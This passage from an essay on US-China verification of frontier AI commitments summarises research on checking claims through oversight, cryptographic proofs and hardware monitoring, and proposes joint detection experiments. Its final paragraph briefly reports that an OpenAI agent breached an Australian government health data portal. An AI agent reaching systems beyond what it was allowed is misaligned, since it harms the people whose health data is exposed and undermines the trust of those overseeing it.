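On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, 12 Chinese and Western scholars published a paper on how the United States and China might check each other's commitments. The paper's publisher, the Safe AI Forum, organises meetings between leading AI scientists from China and the West. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares these meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and helped prepare several treaties.

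In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from past cooperation and consider how to turn broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "developers should test their models for dangerous abilities" might become "this company ran this test on this model before releasing it". A government can refuse checks on a narrow claim without abandoning the broader goal, so negotiators could look for claims that both sides would allow to be checked.

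They discuss three approaches to verification, which they regard as complementary. The names correspond roughly to methods that engineers and arms-control experts already discuss.

| Approach | Methods that seem to fit | Main obstacle for rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Audits, inspections, interviews | People may see too much |
| Proof-based | Cryptographic proofs of a computation | The cost of proving large workloads |
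| Infrastructure-based | Network taps, power sensors, secure chips | Trusting equipment in a rival's data centre |

The United States and China could start with oversight, because it needs the least new technology. For instance, each could let the other watch a safety test on a model it has already released. The other two approaches might eventually expose less, but Shih and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity. They think that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and that public authorities and industry will need to be involved. They also want both sides to be able to trust the research itself. Britain and Norway tried to build that kind of trust by designing their information barrier together.

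An earlier study supports the choice of subject. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assessed whether joint work on verification mechanisms, shared protocols, infrastructure or evaluations might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to sabotage the other. They found verification mechanisms and protocols the most suitable for cooperation, which makes sense because a better network tap does not make anyone's AI more powerful. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both papers, so the two are not independent.

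The new paper shows that Chinese and Western scholars can agree on a research agenda, though none of them can commit a government to it. The scientists in Sweden's seismic group could not commit their governments to a test ban either, but their work proved useful when the governments were ready for one.

### What could a joint experiment test?

Amodo suggests modelling AI verification on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. The Institute for Progress has the most detailed proposal for a similar experiment. Several teams would each receive a cluster of computers using less than a megawatt of power. They would run real AI work, make mock agreements about it and monitor one another. Organisers would award prizes to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that proved another team had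 cheated.

A megawatt would power roughly 700 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. That is far more than the 16 in Lucid's trial but far fewer than a frontier data centre holds. The institute names CAISI and Britain's AISI as possible entrants. If a Chinese team also entered, the competition could become a diplomatic experiment.

A first experiment with China could be smaller and avoid secrets entirely. Both teams could use a model that anyone can download. One team would promise to run only inference and then sometimes hide a training run, while the other tried to detect it with taps, power sensors and recomputation. They would then swap roles. If the verifiers detected all of 20 hidden runs, they could be 95 per cent confident that their chance of detecting another of the same kind was at least 86 per cent, because

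0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

They would also need to test honest runs to measure the rate of false alarms. If 300 honest runs caused no alarm, they could be equally confident that fewer than 1 per cent of honest runs would cause one.

Those figures would probably overstate how well the equipment works. A government that knew a very good way to cheat would want to save it for a real agreement, so its team might not use it. Prizes would tempt a university or a company to reveal its best method, but they probably wouldn't tempt an intelligence agency. The experiment would still expose ordinary faults, and Chinese and American engineers would learn which parts of the equipment the other side distrusted.

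American export rules make it hard to choose hardware for the tests. Washington will not want Chinese engineers taking apart the latest Nvidia servers, but it does license the H200 for sale to China, and Amodo's pilot already runs on a rack of H200s. Four servers at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $1.6 million, so money is not the obstacle. China might reasonably ask for a second set of tests on Huawei chips, since a system that worked only on American chips would not cover the ones Beijing intends to rely on.

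### What role would this leave for other countries?

Perhaps no other countries would need to join at first. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a signatory of the letter, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start a mechanism. The United States and the Soviet Union held their 1988 experiment at their own test sites, and the 2026 dialogue is also between two governments. China's proposed world organisation would give other countries seats, but Trump's opposition to global regulation makes American membership unlikely for now.

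A third country could host the work, since American and Chinese officials may not want each other's engineers in their own laboratories, even to test a public model on licensed chips. Singapore, one of the swing states that Tran describes, would be a more natural host than Britain. But given the new rules on remote access, the host would probably need American permission to use the chips with a Chinese team, so the United States could end the experiment at any time.

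The cost would rise steeply if the host wanted to handle real secrets. The Institute for Progress cites RAND estimates that a data centre able to protect model weights from a hostile state would cost $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. A neutral site for recomputing American and Chinese work would need comparable protection, so Milton's £10 million would not pay for it.

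Testing equipment is a more accessible role. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification. Britain's AISI could attack an American or Chinese device and publish the results, as Lucid's red team plans to do in Europe. Beijing might dismiss a flaw that AISI reported in a Chinese device, but it would have more reason to believe a report of one in an American device, particularly if Chinese engineers could repeat the attack.

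Other countries can also bring the experts together. Such meetings cost very little, and several of the researchers who worked with Bucknall are based in Britain. If officials became interested, a government could propose a technical group with the same narrow mandate as Sweden's, perhaps at the 2027 summit in Geneva. The group could define which claims to check without waiting for Trump and Xi to agree on a limit. Amodo says it lacks that guidance.

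The incident channel, as reported, includes only the United States and China, but other governments have good reasons to want similar warnings. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals, according to VOA. A country in that position would not need China's agreement to ask American companies for signed records of what their agents had done.
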